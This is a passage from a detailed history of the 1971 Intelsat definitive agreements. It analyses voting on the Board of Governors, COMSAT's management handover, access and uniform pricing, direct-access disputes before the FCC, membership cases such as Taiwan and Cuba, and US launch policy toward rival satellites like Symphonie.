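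Article XIII of the treaty required Intelsat to invite international bids for its purchases and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If bids were equally good, it had to award the contract in a way that would "stimulate, in the interests of INTELSAT, world-wide competition." Unlike the interim tie-breaker, which had favored American firms, this one gave Intelsat a reason to choose a newer supplier from another country.

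The tie-breaker could only help a firm that matched the leading bid, though, and American companies still had the most experience. The Board could skip open bidding in emergencies, for contracts of up to $50,000, for administrative purchases better made locally, and where very few firms could meet a necessary specification. The last exception could have protected established satellite suppliers, especially since COMSAT drafted the specifications in the first years. However, if more than one firm could do the work, each had to have an equal chance to bid. The Board also had to approve any contract over $500,000, both before COMSAT asked for bids and before it signed.

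### The four organs

The interim committee's recommendation had included one assembly. The treaty divided its work between governments and investors, so there were four organs:

| Organ | Who took part | How they voted | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member governments | One vote each | Amending the treaty, authorizing specialized services, confirming the Director General |
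| Meeting of Signatories | All investors | One vote each | Raising the capital ceiling, setting general rules for access and charges, amending the Operating Agreement |
| Board of Governors | About 20 Governors, plus up to 5 for regional groups | By investment or by number of Governors | Planning satellites, approving contracts and budgets, setting charges |
| Executive organ | Staff under a Secretary General, later a Director General | No vote | Managing Intelsat under the Board |

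The Assembly normally met every two years and the Meeting every year. Both needed two-thirds of those present and voting to decide a matter of substance. The Meeting consisted of investors, but Article VIII(e) gave every Signatory one vote, whether it held an investment share of 0.05 percent or 50 percent. Descriptions of the Meeting's votes as weighted by investment are wrong.

The treaty named the Assembly as the principal organ, but the Board had more power in practice. On general policy, the Assembly could only express views and make recommendations, which the Board had to consider but could reject. The treaty also prohibited each organ from interfering with another's powers, so even a large majority of governments could not order the Board to build a particular satellite or lower its charges.

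Equal voting had its greatest practical effect on the capital ceiling. If all 76 members of 1970 had attended the Meeting, 26 of them could have stopped an increase. Even with the minimum share each, or 1.3 percent of Intelsat together, they could have kept the largest investors from going above $550 million. They could only block an increase, because the Meeting could not raise the ceiling unless the Board recommended it. Small members had little to gain from blocking satellites they needed themselves, but the power to do so gave them a way to bargain over large investments, which they had lacked on the interim committee.

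### Seats and votes on the Board

A Signatory received its own seat on the treaty's Board of Governors if its investment share reached a minimum, which the Meeting set each year to produce about 20 Governors. Smaller Signatories could combine their shares to reach the minimum. Any five or more unrepresented Signatories from one ITU region could also share a Governor, however little they had invested, but there could be no more than two such groups from a region and five in all. This was close to the American suggestion of 1968, with the regional limits added.

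Annual changes in ownership could have made seats unstable, so a Governor kept the seat until the next annual determination, even if the Signatory's share fell before then. A group, however, could lose its seat if members left.

A Governor's voting participation was the part of the investment share that came from international traffic and certain domestic traffic. Domestic traffic counted if it crossed the high seas or another country's territory, or, with the Meeting's approval, if it linked places separated by exceptional natural barriers. Other domestic use increased a Signatory's ownership but not its vote, so a large country could not gain control of the Board by moving its ordinary internal telephone calls onto Intelsat. Traffic to places such as Hawaii still counted toward the United States' vote.

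No Governor could cast more than 40 percent of the total votes. The treaty divided any excess equally among the other Governors, rather than in proportion to their shares, so the smallest gained the most relative to their shares. Suppose 21 Governors represented all the Signatories, and the United States held a 52 percent share, all of it from traffic that counted for voting. The United States would cast 40 votes out of 100, and the other 20 Governors would split the excess 12, gaining 0.6 each. A Governor representing 2 percent would have 2.6 votes, and one representing 0.3 percent would have 0.9. The United States would still have to provide 52 percent of the capital.

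The Board had to try for unanimity. If it failed, Article IX(j) allowed it to decide a matter of substance in either of two ways:

- **By weighted vote:** At least four Governors had to agree, and they had to hold at least two-thirds of the votes.
- **By head count:** All but three of the Governors had to agree, however many votes they held. On a Board of 21, this meant 18 Governors.

The results in the example would be as follows:

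| Governors in favor | Their votes | Weighted vote | Head count | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and 3 others with 27 votes | 67 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The United States and 15 others with 26 votes | 66 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| All 20 others | 60 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 18 of the others | Less than 60 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 17 of the others | Less than 60 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

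The other 20 Governors together had only 60 votes, less than the 66.7 they needed, so the United States could defeat any weighted vote by itself. But a proposal could also pass by head count if 18 Governors supported it, so the United States needed three allies to block it.

To pass a proposal, the United States also needed the support of at least three other Governors with almost 27 votes between them. To block an American proposal, at least four Governors with more than a third of the votes had to oppose it. In the example, that was more than half of all the votes outside the United States, which would be difficult to collect without several of the larger European users.

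The head count was designed to protect the other members from the largest investor, the United States, but it also let the United States seek blocking votes from very small investors. In a head count, a Governor for a regional group counted as much as the Governor for Britain. Three groups of five Signatories, with each Signatory holding the minimum share, would own only 0.75 percent of Intelsat between them, but their Governors could help the United States stop a proposal that all the other large users supported. A government looking for a third ally might find a few small members easier to persuade than France or West Germany. This gave the small members something to bargain with for the first time.

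The American investment share could fall quite far without changing this result. Any share of 40 percent or more gave the United States the same 40 votes, and any share above one-third was enough to block a weighted vote. At one-third or below, the other Governors could pass proposals by weighted vote without the United States, and the support of three allies might no longer be enough to block them. The head count did not depend on the American share.

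Staying away from meetings also gave a large investor little power to block decisions. A quorum normally required a majority of Governors holding two-thirds of the votes, so the United States in the example could have prevented one by its absence. But 18 of the 21 Governors also made a quorum, whatever their share of the votes. On procedural questions, each Governor had one vote and a simple majority decided. The chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural, and two-thirds of the Governors could overrule him, again with one vote each. A large investor therefore could not force a weighted vote on a procedural question by insisting that it was substantive.

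### Changing the treaty

Article XVII's rules for amendments also combined investment shares with the number of Parties. The Assembly first had to approve an amendment by two-thirds of the Parties present and voting. Governments then had to accept it at home. The amendment could enter into force once accepted by either two-thirds of all the Parties, if they accounted for at least two-thirds of the investment shares, or 85 percent of the Parties, whatever their shares.

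The 40 percent cap applied only to votes on the Board, not to amendments. A country with more than one-third of the investment could therefore block an amendment under the weighted method, but it could not by itself block one accepted by 85 percent of the Parties. If Intelsat had 76 Parties, 65 acceptances would be enough, so the United States would need 11 other governments to withhold acceptance too.

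Blocking an amendment was easier than it sounds, because governments did not have to vote against it. An amendment could not enter into force unless enough governments accepted it within eighteen months of the Assembly's vote, so a slow parliament had the same effect as a determined opponent. This was a serious obstacle to any change, given how narrowly the original agreements had met an eighteen-month deadline.

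Once an amendment entered into force, it bound every Party that had not withdrawn, including those that had rejected it. Changes to the Operating Agreement had to meet similar thresholds, but Signatories approved them instead of governments. These rules made the treaty hard to change, but they prevented the largest investor from having a permanent veto.

### The handover from COMSAT

The members did not remove COMSAT from management at once. On 12 February 1973 it continued as manager on its existing terms, until the new organization could take over some of the work and put the rest under a contract. The contract could run until the end of the sixth year after the treaty entered into force. The remaining deadlines were:

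| Latest date | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| February 1974 | The Board begins a study of permanent management. |
| 31 December 1976 | A Director General takes office and begins to supervise COMSAT. |
| February 1977 | The Board reports to the Assembly. |
| February 1978 | The Assembly adopts a structure for the executive organ. |
| February 1979 | COMSAT's management contract ends and the permanent arrangements are complete. |

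In the first stage, a Secretary General and a small staff took over legal representation, the accounts and general administration. They also calculated investment shares and approved standard earth stations. COMSAT kept the technical and operational work. Its duties included advising on when to buy satellites, negotiating the contracts and arranging launches (COMSAT, 1974). It also drafted specifications and evaluated bids. Intelsat reimbursed COMSAT's costs and paid it a fixed annual fee.

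The treaty gave the Secretary General little power over COMSAT. He could observe major contract negotiations but not take part in them, and he could not supervise COMSAT or act as an intermediary between it and the Board. COMSAT had to give him enough information to keep the Board informed, and it had to provide Governors with what they needed to do their jobs. But the Board still received most of its technical advice from COMSAT, which also represented the Board's largest member.

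The Director General was to have much more authority. Once he took office, he would be responsible for all management, and COMSAT would answer to the Board through him. The Board appointed him, subject to confirmation by the Assembly, where each government had one vote. He could take office in December 1976, even though the report on how to organize his staff was not due until February 1977. The designers may have wanted him to have a say in the final structure, but the treaty contains no explanation for the timing.

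The study had to use reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world, which looks like a precaution against a result that would just confirm COMSAT's position. But the treaty had already fixed part of the outcome by requiring the Director General to contract out technical and operational work "to the maximum extent practicable," either to firms of various nationalities or to a company that Intelsat owned. So although COMSAT lost its guaranteed position as manager, it could still compete for this work after 1979.

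The six-year transition was reasonable on operational grounds, because Intelsat already had customers on several continents and a sudden change of staff could have interrupted their service. The transition also gave COMSAT six more years to shape satellite designs and contracts, including decisions whose effects would outlast its own contract. The restrictions on the Secretary General were harder to justify, because they did more to preserve COMSAT's independence than to keep the satellites working.

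### How far American control fell

The United States lost power most clearly over routine decisions. It had been able to win any ordinary vote on the interim committee by itself, but on the new Board it needed at least three other Governors to pass anything of substance. It had also been able to veto every major decision alone, and now it needed three allies for that too. Both changes applied even if its investment was still above 50 percent, because the cap and the head count took effect immediately, without waiting for its share of the traffic to fall.

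The likelihood that the United States would lose an important vote changed much less. To outvote it, opponents needed nearly the whole Board, including countries with very different interests. The United States needed three allies out of 20, which is not many for a country that the other Governors had to expect would remain their largest customer and source of capital. The rule requiring an attempt at unanimity also gave it time to find those allies. The other Governors would usually have had good reason to compromise with the United States even when they had the votes to override its objection.

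The United States also kept advantages outside the voting rules. Washington became Intelsat's permanent headquarters, and the US government held the official copies of the agreements and recorded ratifications. COMSAT's six-year contract mattered more, because it let the United States keep a central role in preparing the choices the Board voted on. The contract was also the most temporary advantage, since by 1979 the Board was supposed to have its own executive, which could hire COMSAT but would no longer depend on it.

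Formal American control therefore fell sharply in 1973, while American influence probably fell more slowly. The changes met only part of the European complaint of 1969. Governments no longer had to rely on COMSAT to own satellites or enforce contracts on their behalf, and they could outvote it if they were nearly united, but a few European countries still could not set Board policy against American wishes. Developing countries gained less on the Board, apart from the regional seats, but they now had equal votes on the capital ceiling, treaty amendments and the general rules for access and charges.

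## How access was guaranteed, priced and withdrawn

Article III(a) of the treaty contained the access promise. It made Intelsat's "prime objective" to provide satellite capacity for international public telecommunications, on a commercial basis and "on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world." Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* describes the aim more broadly, as guaranteeing international service to every nation on earth. The treaty promised less, because it covered only capacity in orbit, which users had to pay for, and it referred to areas without giving any right to individual people or companies. Whether someone in Mauritania could telephone Paris also depended on the Mauritanian and French telephone administrations, over which Intelsat had little power.

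The text in the United Nations Treaty Series also ranked the uses of the satellites. International telephone calls, telex, data and television came first, along with domestic services that crossed the high seas or another country. Other domestic services had nondiscriminatory access only if they did not impair Intelsat's ability to meet its prime objective. Specialized services, such as navigation, weather observation and television broadcast directly to homes, had no guaranteed access. Intelsat could carry them if the Assembly of Parties, the body of member governments, authorized them and they did not harm public telecommunications.

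### From application to service

If the telephone ministry of a small member country wanted 20 circuits to France, it first needed an approved earth station. Articles 14 and 15 of the Operating Agreement set out the application procedures. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake de Internationale Organisatie Telecommunicatiesatellieten „INTELSAT”* (1972), from the Dutch treaty series, includes the English text. Only the country's Signatory could apply for approval, even if a private company owned the station. In that case, the Signatory also had to answer to Intelsat for the station's compliance with technical rules, unless the government took on that responsibility.

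Under the 1973 arrangements, the Secretary General approved standard stations. For a nonstandard station, COMSAT evaluated the application and the Board of Governors decided. A smaller antenna was cheaper but collected less of the signal, so it generally needed more of the satellite's power for each circuit. This was a good reason for closer review, but the review added a step for the stations that poor countries could most easily afford. The Board could decide on an application before the Meeting of Signatories had agreed on general rules, so a dispute over the rules did not have to delay the decision.

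The Signatory then applied for capacity. The Board set the terms of allotment within the general rules that the Meeting adopted under Article VIII(b)(v). COMSAT assigned the units while it was manager. Intelsat allotted the capacity to the Signatory, even if someone else would use it, and held the Signatory responsible for meeting the terms.

The ministry also needed an agreement with the French telephone administration. Under Article II(c), the two administrations negotiated directly over the traffic and how to divide the revenue. Each normally supplied a half-circuit, which linked its own network to the satellite. Intelsat could allot capacity to the small country, but the treaty did not oblige France to provide the other half-circuit.

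Countries outside Intelsat could also apply for access. Articles 14 and 15 let a "duly authorized telecommunications entity" apply on behalf of a territory outside any Party's jurisdiction. Article X(a)(xii) let the Board set the terms, but required it to follow the rule of equal charges. A government could therefore use the satellites without investing in them, but it would have no vote and no share of the revenue.

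### Complaints and arbitration

A government that believed Intelsat had treated it unfairly could complain to the Assembly, and a Signatory could complain to the Meeting. Other users could complain to the Meeting only through the Board. The Meeting could express a view on their complaints, but the treaty gave it no power to order a remedy.

Members also had a stronger remedy, arbitration. Article XVIII required it for legal disputes between Intelsat and a Party, or between Parties, that they did not settle within a reasonable time. Article 20 of the Operating Agreement did the same for Signatories. The complainant chose one arbitrator, and the respondent had 60 days to name another. The two then had 30 days to choose a president from a panel of eleven legal experts. If they could not agree, the panel's chairman had another ten days to choose one. A complainant might therefore wait about 100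 days for a tribunal. The respondent could not prevent one by refusing to name an arbitrator, because the chairman could name one instead.

The tribunal could indicate provisional measures to protect each side's rights while it considered the case. Its ruling was binding, and it could declare void any decision of the Board, the Meeting or the Assembly that breached the agreements. This especially protected small members, since a country with a 0.05 percent share could win a discrimination case even though it had no chance of winning a weighted vote on the issue. But only members could bring a case under these provisions. A company that objected to its own Signatory's prices had to rely on national law, and a government outside Intelsat had no general right to arbitration.

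### The same charge for each type of use

Article V(d) required Intelsat to charge all applicants the same rate for the same type of use. The Board defined the types of use and the units for measuring them. Intelsat could therefore charge different rates for a full-time telephone circuit and an hour of television, but it had to charge France and Senegal the same rate for the same kind of circuit. Under Article VII(c)(v), the Assembly reviewed the general rules on charges to make sure they did not discriminate.

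The rule helped countries on routes with little traffic. Suppose, using invented figures, that Intelsat spent $60 million a year on satellites that carried 15,000 circuits over the Atlantic, and $20 million on one that carried 2,500 over the Indian Ocean. A charge based on regional costs would be $4,000 a circuit for Atlantic users and $8,000 for Indian Ocean users. A single charge of about $4,570 would cover the whole $80 million. Atlantic users would pay 14 percent more than their regional cost, and Indian Ocean users 43 percent less. A uniform charge could therefore transfer money between regions without an aid budget. But if the Atlantic users left for a cheaper satellite, Intelsat would lose the revenue that kept the Indian Ocean charge down.

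The transfer went to regions with expensive service, whether or not they were poor, so a poor country on a busy route helped pay for service to a wealthy country on a route with little traffic. Article V(d) also ruled out discounts for low incomes, because it required the same rates for the same use. This was consistent with the commercial aim in Article III(a).

Signatories also had to pay in US dollars or a currency freely convertible into dollars. This made the uniform rate harder for some members to pay, since a telephone ministry might have plenty of local revenue but not enough foreign exchange.

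### Costs and risks outside the promise

For a small country, the earth station could cost much more than the satellite capacity. Early stations cost up to $10 million each. Spread over 15 years, without interest, staff or repairs, that comes to about $667,000 a year. Using the invented satellite charge of $4,570, the annual cost per circuit would be:

| Circuits in use | Earth station | Satellite charge | Total |
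|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $33,330 | $4,570 | $37,900 |
| 200 | $3,330 | $4,570 | $7,900 |

The smaller user would pay nearly five times as much per circuit, although Intelsat charged both the same. Even if satellite capacity were free, the smaller user would still pay more than four times the larger user's total per circuit. Neighboring countries could reduce the difference by sharing an earth station, or by choosing a cheaper type of station if the Board approved it, but the treaty did not require Intelsat to pay for either.

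Intelsat also did not guarantee continuous service. Under Article 18 of the Operating Agreement, it owed its Signatories no compensation if service was late, faulty or unavailable. This probably kept the charge lower, since Intelsat did not have to cover telephone administrations' lost revenue. It also left countries with the fewest alternatives most exposed, because a satellite failure might cut off most of their international calls.

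Article III(d) kept specialized services for military purposes off the shared satellites. The definition of public telecommunications, which included ordinary leased circuits, had no similar exclusion. A defense ministry that leased a circuit could therefore have reasonably argued that Article III(d) did not apply, but it could not demand that Intelsat add a military navigation service to its satellites.

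The treaty did not settle who came first when capacity was short, either. Public international services had priority over other domestic and specialized ones, but this ranking did not determine which of two telephone administrations would get the last circuit on a satellite. The Meeting and the Board had to make rules for this. By the late 1990s, Intelsat let customers reserve capacity in advance, which favored those who could predict their needs and commit money early.

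### The dispute over Signatories as gatekeepers

For years, a company that wanted Intelsat capacity normally had to get it through its national Signatory. In many countries the Signatory was also the telephone monopoly, so it could decide whether to sell capacity to a potential competitor and at what price. Companies in the same country could therefore be treated unequally, even if Intelsat treated all countries equally.

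In the United States, some users had to go through two intermediaries, a telecommunications carrier and COMSAT, to reach Intelsat. The FCC (1966) considered how far the law allowed anyone other than a carrier to deal with COMSAT directly. A broadcaster that gained that right would still be buying from COMSAT rather than from Intelsat.

Intelsat changed its procedures in 1992 to let non-Signatories contract with it directly if their country allowed it. These customers paid the same charges as Signatories but did not have to invest and had no vote. The FCC's *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999) introduced the option in the United States from December 1999 and counted 94 other member countries that already had it. Intelsat then had 143 members, so about 48 still lacked direct access. Intelsat's rules no longer required customers to go through a Signatory, so the restrictions that remained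 in 1999 were mostly a choice by governments.

American customers could save between 10 and 71 percent of COMSAT's published rates, according to the FCC. It let COMSAT recover some of its costs as Signatory through a surcharge of 5.58 percent on what direct customers paid Intelsat. If the FCC calculated the savings before the surcharge, the range works out as follows:

| For service that COMSAT sold at $100 | Smallest saving | Largest saving |
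|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's charge | $90 | $29 |
| COMSAT's markup over that charge | 11 percent | 245 percent |
| Direct price with surcharge | $95 | $31 |

The upper figure is very high for an intermediary, but it is the top of a range that does not show what a typical customer paid. COMSAT may also have charged large customers on long-term contracts less than its published rates. Some of the markup presumably paid for sales and customer service. But the FCC considered 5.58 percent a reasonable recovery for the Signatory expenses in question, so the largest markups are hard to justify by the cost of representing the United States in Intelsat.

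COMSAT also kept its return on investment when American companies bought directly, because their use still counted toward the American investment, on which COMSAT earned 14 to 18 percent at the time. Direct access therefore threatened COMSAT's markup more than its income as an owner.

Earlier in 1999, the FCC (1999) had addressed the "non-competitive" markets that produced 8 percent of COMSAT's Intelsat revenue. It had already ended rate regulation in the markets that produced the other 92 percent. The large savings are therefore somewhat surprising, because competition should have reduced COMSAT's prices in most places. Perhaps the largest markups were in the non-competitive markets, few customers paid the published rates, or the FCC overestimated the strength of competition.

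Direct access also created a conflict over the uniform charge. Suppose American users accounted for 20 percent of Intelsat's traffic and COMSAT owned 20 percent of Intelsat. If Intelsat set its charges $10 million below cost, the American users would save $2 million and COMSAT would lose $2 million as an investor. When COMSAT bought all the American capacity, the two amounts canceled out. With direct access, COMSAT's competitors could receive the saving while COMSAT bore the loss.

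The FCC worried that a foreign Signatory that dominated its home market might support charges below cost, then buy direct access from the United States and undercut COMSAT there. It therefore restricted Signatories that controlled at least half of the Intelsat capacity used in their home market. They could buy direct access from the United States only to serve other markets. The concern was reasonable but hypothetical. A low charge would also have reduced the Signatories' own return, and they would have needed enough votes on the Board to set it.

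### Why direct customers still could not get capacity

The right to buy directly was of limited use if COMSAT already held the capacity. Congress asked the FCC to check whether American users had enough opportunity to obtain it. The FCC's *Availability of INTELSAT Space Segment Capacity to Users and Service Providers* (2000) measured capacity in transponder units of 36 megahertz, where a transponder is the part of a satellite that receives and retransmits a band of signals. Intelsat had about 257 units that users could reach from the United States:

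| | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| COMSAT, under contract or reserved | 153 | about 59 percent |
| American direct customers | 10 | about 4 percent |
| Uncommitted | 64 | about 25 percent |
| Remainder | 30 | about 12 percent |

Although 64 units were uncommitted, they were scattered over 13 satellites, and about 85 percent of the transponders had less than 6 megahertz free. Telephone companies with established foreign partners mainly needed six of the satellites, which had 42 units available between them. A company could move to an emptier satellite only if its foreign partner could use it too.

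Intelsat's reservation system favored existing customers. A guaranteed reservation ensured that capacity would be available on the agreed date. A first-refusal reservation held the customer's place until someone else wanted the capacity. The holder then had to upgrade to a guarantee, switch to other capacity or give it up. Long-term leases in service automatically carried first refusal at renewal, so a new customer might have to wait behind COMSAT even if it paid the same rate.

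COMSAT replied that it used nearly everything it had bought and had no reason to pay for idle capacity. COMSAT and Lockheed Martin blamed a temporary shortage, which they expected new satellites to relieve. Their competitors Sprint and WorldCom argued that the cause did not matter if users could not obtain service. The FCC agreed that it could find the opportunities insufficient without deciding whether COMSAT was hoarding capacity. It ordered COMSAT and the direct customers to negotiate in good faith, and did not rule out stronger action.

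COMSAT's explanation was plausible, since Intelsat planned to increase capacity accessible from the United States to about 430 units by 2003. But COMSAT could also have had an unfair advantage even if capacity was short. It had been the only American buyer until 1999, so a system that protected existing leases also protected the results of its earlier monopoly. More satellites would ease the problem only if they served the routes new customers needed and COMSAT did not reserve most of their capacity first.

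### How rights and membership could end

The treaty treated unpaid capital contributions differently from unpaid charges for service:

| What went wrong | Immediate consequence | How membership could end |
|---|---|---|
| A Signatory's capital contribution was three months late | Its rights stopped automatically | After three more months, the Board could recommend withdrawal to the Meeting |
| A Signatory broke another obligation and did not correct it within three months of notice | The Board could suspend its rights | The Board could recommend withdrawal to the Meeting |
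| A Party broke the treaty | No automatic suspension | The Assembly could find that the Party had broken it and deem it to have withdrawn |
| A user's charges were three months overdue | The Board had to impose "appropriate sanctions" | Not automatically, though a Signatory's failure to pay could also count as a breach |

The Meeting and the Assembly could remove a member by their usual two-thirds vote, as long as a majority of members attended. If Intelsat had 76 Parties and only 39 attended, 26 of them could expel a country, in principle even the United States. Expelling the United States, the largest source of capital, would have been expensive for the other members because Intelsat would have had to buy out its share.

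The Assembly could expel a Party only if it found that the Party had failed to meet an obligation under the treaty. A war, a revolution or an unrecognized government was not enough by itself. Article XVI(n) also gave members some protection from political decisions at the ITU, because a change in a member's status there could not directly require it to leave Intelsat. The member could still face pressure to resign.

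A suspended Signatory lost its rights, presumably including voting and applying for new capacity, but kept its obligations, including payment. The treaty did not specify whether Intelsat had to disconnect circuits already in use. Disconnecting them would have put pressure on the Signatory to settle its debt, but it would also have reduced the call revenue available to pay it.

A country could remain in Intelsat after losing its Signatory. Its government could act as Signatory itself, appoint another body or withdraw. Britain, for example, changed its Signatory from the Post Office to British Telecommunications and remained a Party.

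A government that left lost its votes, but Article 21 of the Operating Agreement entitled its Signatory to the value of its investment. For example, a Signatory with 0.5 percent of an organization valued at $300 million would be due $1.5 million. It would normally still have to contribute to satellites that Intelsat had ordered before receiving notice of the withdrawal. If Intelsat still owed $40 million on them, the Signatory's share would be $200,000. Intelsat did not have to pay the $1.5 million immediately and could repay it at the same pace as it repaid capital to other Signatories.

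The former member could then apply for capacity under the rules for nonmembers, at the same rate. Expulsion was therefore a weak punishment if Intelsat kept supplying service. Continued service was consistent with a promise to serve all areas of the world, because people could keep making calls after their government broke the rules. But the former member no longer controlled any votes on the terms of service, and it could start a new arbitration under the treaty only in limited circumstances.

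### Taiwan, Vietnam and Cuba

The Republic of China, the government on Taiwan, ratified the treaty in February 1972, four months after the UN gave China's seat to the People's Republic. It remained a member until 1976, when it notified the United States on 10 September that it was withdrawing. The withdrawal took effect on 10 December, after the normal three months, according to the treaty's footnotes in the United Nations Treaty Series. The People's Republic joined on 16 August 1977 and declared that the signatures by the "Chiang clique" had been illegal and void.

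Taiwan formally left by its own choice, so Intelsat did not use its expulsion procedure. Taiwan may plausibly have been pressured to leave so that Beijing could join, which it did eight months later, but the timing doesn't prove this.

The dates also do not show whether Taiwan lost service. When neither government belonged to Intelsat, a Taiwanese telecommunications body could apply under the rules for territories outside a Party's jurisdiction. After Beijing joined, Taiwan could argue that those rules still applied because the People's Republic did not govern the island. Beijing could answer that the island was part of its territory, so only its own Signatory could apply for an earth station there. The treaty did not resolve this conflict, though it let the Assembly decide on formal relations with states outside Intelsat. Taiwan therefore had a reasonable case for continued service but no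 certain right to it.

Vietnam, by contrast, kept its formal membership after a change of government. The Republic of Viet-Nam in the south had joined the treaty before the north won the war in 1975, and in May 1978 the new Socialist Republic declared that it would remain a member. This does not show that Vietnam's satellite service continued during the fighting.

Algeria, Egypt, Kuwait and Lebanon belonged to Intelsat alongside Israel but declared that their membership did not imply recognition of it. These statements did not exempt them from any obligation, because the treaty allowed no reservations. Egypt withdrew its statement in February 1980. South Africa, then under apartheid, signed in August 1971, and the treaty record that the UN published in 1981 lists no South African withdrawal.

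Cuba is the best example of access without membership. An FCC order (1993) authorized COMSAT to provide Intelsat capacity for voice, data and private lines between the United States and Cuba. For one data service, the American carrier Sprint had a Cuban partner that would supply the matching half-circuits. Cuba did not join Intelsat until 31 October 2000, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Cuba's telephone administration could therefore use Intelsat for American traffic at least seven years before its government had a vote.

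The Cuban order also shows that the United States could control the American half of a call without asking Intelsat to exclude Cuba. American carriers needed authorization from the FCC, had to obtain the capacity from COMSAT, and could use it only after COMSAT filed its prices. The nondiscrimination rule bound Intelsat when it allotted capacity, but did not require two hostile countries to connect their telephone networks.

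North Korea joined even later, on 24 May 2001, in the last year of the intergovernmental organization. By then, nearly any government could join, since the main qualification was ITU membership and there was no political test. Neither case shows how Intelsat handled a member under broad international sanctions, or one that could not pay, because Cuba was outside Intelsat when the FCC issued its order and North Korea was a member for only a few months.

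### Coverage, prices and benefits

Intelsat achieved its aim of global coverage by July 1969, four years after Early Bird. Few of the countries its satellites covered could have launched one of their own. Membership rose from 67 at the 1969 conference to 76 in 1970 and 143 by 1999. Wealthy countries had negotiated the interim agreements, but poorer ones joined later, including Bangladesh and Mali in 1976, Chad and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) in 1977, and Niger and Guinea in 1980.

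Membership is a poor measure of use, however. A country could hold the minimum share without having an earth station, and a nonmember could be a regular customer. The FCC wrote in 2000 that Intelsat's 17 satellites provided service to more than 99 percent of the world's population. This figure is more useful as a measure of how many people lived in places the satellites could serve, since a person also needed a telephone and a local network connected to an earth station.

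The American prices also make it hard to judge from Intelsat's charges alone how much callers benefited. Where the FCC found the largest saving, Intelsat received only $29 of every $100 that a customer paid COMSAT. If Intelsat had halved its charge, COMSAT could have passed on the $14.50 or kept it. A telephone monopoly in a poorer country had the same choice, and a finance ministry that depended on the monopoly's revenue had a reason to keep the price high. The uniform charge could therefore benefit a poor country's treasury without making calls cheaper for its citizens.

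Countries on thin routes probably still gained substantially. They could buy a small amount of capacity without paying for a whole satellite, and Article V(d) prevented Intelsat from charging them extra because their region was expensive to serve. A country with a good submarine cable gained less than one that would otherwise have relied on radio or routed its calls through a former colonial power. The smallest users gained the least from the uniform charge relative to their total costs, because the earth station made up so much of their bill.

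## Rival satellites, launch permission and the end of the single system

The uniform charge could subsidize thin routes only while countries with busy routes kept their traffic on Intelsat. The United States wanted the definitive agreements to preserve a single global system and make Intelsat's judgments on other satellites binding. France and several other governments wanted the right to build regional systems. The two sides compromised in Article XIV of the 1971 treaty, which allowed members to build or use other satellites but required them to consult Intelsat first.

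### What members had to do before using another satellite

The procedure depended on what the satellite was for:

| Service | Who reviewed the plan | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public telecommunications | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility |
| International public telecommunications | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm to Intelsat, and direct links through Intelsat |
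| Specialized services, such as navigation | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility |

Technical compatibility meant the new satellite would not interfere with Intelsat's radio frequencies or orbital positions. Only the review of international services protected Intelsat's revenue. The text in the United Nations Treaty Series does not define "significant economic harm" by a percentage of lost traffic, a period of years or a method of calculation. The Assembly also had to consider whether members could still set up direct links through Intelsat, presumably so that a regional group would not close its routes to everyone else.

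These duties covered using a satellite as well as building one. A member that rented a few circuits on a Soviet satellite for international calls had to consult the Assembly, just as it would if it launched its own satellite. The duties also covered private companies, because the government or Signatory had to consult on behalf of anyone in its jurisdiction.

The Assembly and the Board had six months to respond, and they could only make recommendations. A member that refused to consult would have broken the treaty and could have faced arbitration or expulsion. A member that consulted and then ignored the recommendations was in a much stronger position. Intelsat could have argued that Article XIV(a) obliged members to further the aims in the preamble, which included a single global system. But a tribunal would have been reluctant to treat a recommendation as an order, because the negotiators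 had rejected binding decisions.

Article XIV(g) exempted satellites used "solely for national security purposes" from these rules. A defense ministry that also sold circuits to the public would have lost the exemption, but the treaty gave Intelsat no power to inspect a military satellite.

### How the United States used its rockets

A government that could launch its own satellites could largely ignore a recommendation. In the 1960s, however, no Western European country had a rocket that could put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit. The United States could therefore protect Intelsat by deciding which satellites it would launch and which parts its companies could export.

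The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) made this official policy. The original version required written assurances from governments that wanted help. A more flexible revision in July 1967 allowed the United States to refuse technology if it was critical to building a communications satellite capability and officials had determined that the recipient would use it in a way inconsistent with the single global system.

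The restrictions covered complete satellites and rockets, their components, detailed engineering drawings, manufacturing methods and launches. They applied to experimental as well as operational satellites. Officials could investigate an applicant's real intentions and enforce a refusal by denying an export license. Earth stations were exempt, which made commercial sense because each new one was a potential Intelsat customer.

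The policy was less strict about the American government's own satellites. The White House allowed separate systems for needs that commercial service could not meet, or when the President found them necessary in the national interest. It also encouraged selected allies to use the American military system rather than develop their own. European governments could reasonably conclude that the United States did not apply the single-system principle equally.

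Some American officials thought the policy might backfire. James Webb, the head of NASA, called the restrictions a political irritant in Europe. Welsh, who had drafted Kennedy's satellite bill, predicted in 1966 that the international system would break up unless the United States encouraged regional systems to join it. Those in favor of relaxing the policy argued that Intelsat could influence a regional system that cooperated with it, but not one that Europeans built in reaction to an American refusal.

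### What France and Germany wanted from Symphonie

France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to merge their national projects into Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites over the Atlantic. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, an online history, traces the cooperation to the Franco-German treaty of 1963. The two governments split the costs and contracts equally, and Belgium later took a 4 percent share. Each satellite could carry two television channels or several hundred telephone channels. One antenna transmitted to Europe, the Middle East and most of Africa, and the other to parts of the Americas.

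In *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that the two governments wanted to catch up with American aerospace technology, win more of Intelsat's contracts and gain political influence, especially in developing countries. The hope for contracts was realistic. Firms outside the United States had received none of the work on Intelsat's first generation of satellites, 3 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third, but 28 to 37 percent on the fourth. The increase fits the CIA's view that building satellites made European firms more credible suppliers, though it does not prove that Symphonie was the cause.

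By early 1971 Intelsat had spent 92 percent of its funds in the United States, buying almost everything from American companies. The United States had provided only 52 percent of its capital, and the other members together had provided the rest.

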